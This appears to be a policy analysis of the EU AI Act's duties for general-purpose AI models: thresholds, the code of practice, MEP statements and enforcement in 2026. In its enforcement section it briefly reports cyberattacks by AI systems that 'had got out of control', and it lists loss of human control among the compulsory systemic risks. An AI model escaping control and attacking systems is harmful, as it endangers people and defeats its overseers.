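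The alternatives also had problems. Google admitted in its paper that suitable benchmarks were not yet common or well defined. Stanford's researchers had proposed a threshold based on a model's impact on society, such as its number of users, and Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the final Act departed from this. But a developer learns how many users a model has only after releasing it, and should deal with the risks before then.

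The lower boundary, for what counts as a GPAI model at all, took longer to settle. The Act defines a GPAI model in words, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a figure only on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. In June 2026, Teichmann still found it unclear how open a model must be to qualify for the open-source exemption (*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

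The upper threshold is clear but ageing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it and that the Commission had made no commitment. Article 51 requires an update when one is necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text of July 2026 still has 10^25. A higher figure would better fit the idea of "the most advanced models", but raising it would leave a company planning a training run unsure which duties would apply at the end of it. The first step in Clune's argument is therefore about half right, because the Act fixed the upper threshold early enough to be useful to developers but fixed the lower one rather late.

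### Whether trust brings investment and use

There is little evidence for this step. The Commission has been able to fine GPAI providers only since 2 August 2026, so people have seen little oversight that they could trust. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen made much the same argument as Clune in July 2025, saying that legal certainty would help companies "innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. But the Commission enforces the rules, and her statement describes their aim without showing that they achieve it.

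The share of Irish enterprises using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 14.9% in 2024, according to figures cited by the country's Department of Enterprise. The GPAI duties began to apply only in August 2025, so they can't have caused the increase directly. Some firms may have gained confidence from knowing a law was coming, but cheaper and better AI tools are a simpler explanation. The increase shows at least that AI use can grow quickly without these rules in force.

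Politicians who support the Act have since conceded that parts of it created obstacles. The European Commission said that consultations in 2025 had "revealed implementation challenges", and proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Ireland's enterprise minister, Peter Burke, welcomed the agreement on them for "reducing unnecessary barriers to investment and innovation", according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2026). This counts against a general claim that the Act attracts investment. It is weaker evidence about foundation models, because the amendments mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems and simplified documentation for smaller firms, as one of Parliament's negotiators described in The Parliament Magazine's *Ireland's digital moment*. The official text marks no changes to Articles 51 and 53.

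### What the rules cost

DIGITALEUROPE warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring one AI-enabled product to market under the Act. This alarming figure concerns firms that sell products, and the recruitment firm would face such costs even if the Act did not cover foundation models. Duties on the model's developer might lower those costs, because the firm would no longer have to find out for itself what the developer already knows.

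Stanford CRFM proposed its own list of disclosures, most of them adapted from Parliament's text, and judged that nearly all would add minimal costs for developers. It expected "some cost" for describing data sources, summarising the data and explaining risks. These informal estimates left out legal staff, and legal review may well be the expensive part. CRFM could not estimate the cost of the duties for upper-tier models, but thought it would be small compared with the cost of building the models.

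The Commission's guidelines also limit the burden on firms that adapt somebody else's model. Such a firm becomes a GPAI provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the recruitment firm trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens, it would use about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the original 6.3 × 10^24. It would therefore not become a GPAI provider, though it would still have its duties as provider of a high-risk system. Clune's modest claim holds up fairly well on cost, at least for the lower tier.

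### Regulating models or their uses

The three governments' objection was about more than cost. If risk lies only in uses, a duty on the model burdens harmless uses along with dangerous ones, so some of the effort of complying is wasted however clear the rules are. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* replied that companies such as OpenAI already charge for access to their models, so the model is a product. Teichmann argues that developers should answer for the architecture, training data and built-in safeguards because they choose them.

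The objection is strongest where a developer has to guess at harms that depend on what a customer does, as Article 28b would often have required. It is weaker against Article 55, because a model that can help somebody write malware has that ability before any customer decides how to use it, and only the developer can test for it before release. Cybersecurity also falls to the developer, because a customer who rents access to a model cannot stop a thief from copying its weights.

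## Adoption in 2024 and the 2025 letter on the code of practice

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Clune had spoken for the EPP in the debate the day before. According to Parliament's record, she called the Act "the foundation", with implementation and international cooperation still to come. She said it would set clear rules for developing and using AI and foster accountability "along our value chains". She did not mention general-purpose models or systemic risk.

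Other speakers did bring up these models. Breton explained both tiers and said that an AI law without measures on large general-purpose models would not have worked. He credited the initiative to Parliament's rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs. That supports Clune's earlier phrase "our proposal" if she meant the negotiators as a group, but not if she meant the EPP. Van Sparrentak regretted that mandatory testing would cover only the largest models. Clune had defended rules for foundation models in December, just after three governments tried to replace them with a code of conduct. By March the text was final, and she may have seen no need to defend the rules again.

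She also told members that the Act would provide legal certainty. Voss, speaking for the Legal Affairs Committee, said in the same debate that the Act's unclear wording had created legal uncertainty, which the new AI Office urgently needed to resolve. He warned against turning the EU into the world's parking-ticket authority.

Clune's claim that the Act bans "discriminatory algorithms" was too broad. The Act bans some, such as systems that infer a person's ethnicity from biometric data, but software that ranks CVs unfairly falls under the high-risk rules.

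### What Clune told the public about language models

Clune said more about language models outside Parliament. On 14 March 2024 she issued a release, *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence*, through the EPP Group's Irish delegation. Much of its wording appeared later that month in a paid article under her name, *Regulating artificial intelligence*. The *Irish Times* ran the article as an advertising feature, without newsroom involvement, and the *Irish Examiner* ran it as sponsored content.

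In both texts, Clune said that companies developing large language models and generative AI would "have to follow new transparency rules" if they wanted to keep operating in the EU. That is a fair short description of the lower tier, but it leaves out the upper tier. She did not use the term "systemic risk" or describe the upper tier's duties in the speech, the release or the article.

The omission is odd because she began the article by writing that AI was "forcefully influencing global security" and reshaping international power. Transparency rules are a weak answer to dangers of that size. Her readers would have learned about those rules but not about the Act's better answer, which was to require some developers of large models to make them safer.

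She also said that chatbots and systems able to create deepfakes would "have to clearly show that their content is AI generated". The final rules are more complicated:

- a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine;
- deepfakes must carry a visible label;
- providers of generative systems must add machine-readable marks, which software can detect but a reader may never notice;
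- AI-written text needs a visible label only if somebody publishes it to inform people on a matter of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

An advertisement written with a chatbot would not normally need a visible label. The duties also apply to AI systems and the people who use them, so a small firm selling an image generator built on a rented model can't leave all of these duties to the model's developer.

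"Companies will be accountable for the AI they develop", Clune added in the release, though not in the article. They are accountable in that regulators can fine them, but the Act gives no compensation to a job applicant harmed by a biased ranking. Compensation is a matter for liability law, and Parliament voted on new rules for defective products on the day of the AI debate.

In both texts, Clune asked European leaders to take "a far more active role" in promoting AI, particularly in education, health care and tackling climate change. In the article, she also called for closer ties with industry and universities and for investment in public digital infrastructure. She said Europe had to set a gold standard for regulation while gaining a technological advantage, "a fine balancing act" that could and must succeed. As evidence that regulation was necessary, she noted that Google, Microsoft and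 Meta accepted the need for it.

She was more confident about safety, writing that people expect AI to be safe and that regulation can ensure this. For the most capable models, the Act relied on a code of practice that did not exist yet to set out most of the method for dealing with systemic risks.

### How the draft code made some risks optional

A provider may follow the code to show that it meets its duties, at least until technical standards are ready. Independent experts led the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, had two commitments for every GPAI provider and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk.

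Those providers first had to choose which risks to assess, and a developer does not test for or reduce a risk it has left off its list. The first draft had listed six systemic risks. As Torchio and Goodger describe, the second draft divided risks into two classes and moved those to fundamental rights and public security into the lower one, labelled "additional risks for consideration". The third draft weakened the label further, to risks for "potential consideration".

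The third draft still required developers to assess four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. If a very capable model had learned from biased hiring records and thousands of recruitment firms used it, its developer could have signed the code and tested for those four risks without checking how the model treated women's CVs.

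### The letter of March 2025

Seven current and former MEPs protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Carme Artigas, the former Spanish minister who had led the Council's side of the trilogues, also signed. Clune, who had left office eight months earlier, appears as a former member and shadow rapporteur. The other MEPs were Benifei, Voss, Hahn, Van Sparrentak, the social democrat Petar Vitanov and the Green Sergey Lagodinsky. Because the letter was joint, none of its arguments can be attributed to Clune in particular.

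The signatories objected that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". This, they wrote, was "never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They were worried about developers that might adopt more extreme political positions, make election manipulation easier, contribute to discrimination or restrict the freedom of information, just as more businesses and people were coming to rely on AI. (The draft's compulsory category of harmful manipulation might have covered some of this, though probably not discrimination.)

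The signatories thought the drafters had confused the test for selecting models with the list of risks to assess. A model's capabilities or reach put it in the upper tier, but its provider must then address systemic risks in general, including those to fundamental rights. A recital also mentions democratic processes and harmful bias. The signatories compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess a broad set of risks because of their size.

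The signatories also objected on constitutional grounds. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, only the legislature can adopt the essential rules of a law, so a code of practice could not narrow what Parliament and the Council had agreed. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect against risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

They were right that the Act's wording includes fundamental rights. Their claim that risks from an upper-tier model need no further test of severity is harder to accept, because a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Ordinary bias in ranking CVs may not meet that condition, since much weaker models show it too.

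The letter is fairly good evidence of what the negotiators intended. Its signatories had taken part in the talks and ranged from Voss, who often complained of overregulation, to Van Sparrentak, who wanted stricter rules. But Tudorache did not sign, and neither did any government, so Artigas could speak about what she had negotiated but no longer for the Council. The letter's use of "suddenly" is questionable, because the second draft had already put fundamental rights in the weaker class.

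This is the only known text under Clune's name that discusses systemic risk. It is also her last known public statement on the Act.

### The case for a shorter list

Torchio and Goodger acknowledge that defining systemic risk too broadly could burden developers enough to hold back even low-risk models. They report that some experts thought the code stretched the Act's principles, and that industry, especially foreign companies, strongly opposed strict risk measures.

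There is also a practical argument for starting with a few severe dangers. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but testing how it will affect democracy is much harder. The high-risk rules already cover discrimination in hiring.

That argument works better for some rights than for others. A recruitment firm can't remove a bias from a model it rents, and the same bias may affect thousands of firms. It seems reasonable to expect the developer to look for such biases without holding the developer responsible for every use of the model. The list of compulsory risks is too short if it leaves that search optional, even if the four risks on it deserve most of the testing.

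### What the final code did

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, without the two classes of risk that the letter's signatories had criticised. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the change and noted that fundamental rights now appeared among the types of risk to consider. Those who sign the code must also examine whether other dangers, such as major accidents or harm to mental health, are systemic.

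The letter's signatories got much of what they wanted, although the code still treats the four severe dangers differently from risks to fundamental rights. Upper-tier developers that sign the code must treat those four as systemic. They must also analyse any risk to fundamental rights, but may conclude that it is not systemic and go no further. Torchio and Goodger wanted future versions to name discrimination explicitly. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the change, since other critics had made the same complaint about the draft.

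The code also requires outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, unless they are similarly safe to models that already comply. This comes closer to the "audits" Clune had mentioned in July 2023 than Article 28b did. Most leading Western developers signed the code. Meta, one of the three companies she had cited as accepting the need for regulation, refused, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

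### Enforcement in 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from GPAI providers, access their models for evaluation and order them to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These limits are higher than those in Parliament's 2023 text.

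The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Such requests are an early step and do not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

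The disagreement over the code is now about the regulator's priorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must address. But the AI Office has limited staff, and recent incidents have drawn attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not devote its enforcement resources to those two risks alone. Voss told Bertuzzi that he hoped the office would not "waste their energy on niche concerns" and would work closely with the Commission's platform regulators. He did not say which concerns he meant, so his remark does not show that he had changed his mind since the letter.

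The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the duties on GPAI models. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026). The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also moved the deadline for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content to 2 December 2026.

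The high-risk duties for the small recruitment firm with the CV-ranking product will now start on 2 December 2027. The model's developer already has to give the firm information, unless the open-source exemption applies, so the firm has more than a year to use it before its own duties begin. If the developer refuses, the firm can complain to the AI Office through the channel it has opened for downstream providers to report alleged infringements.
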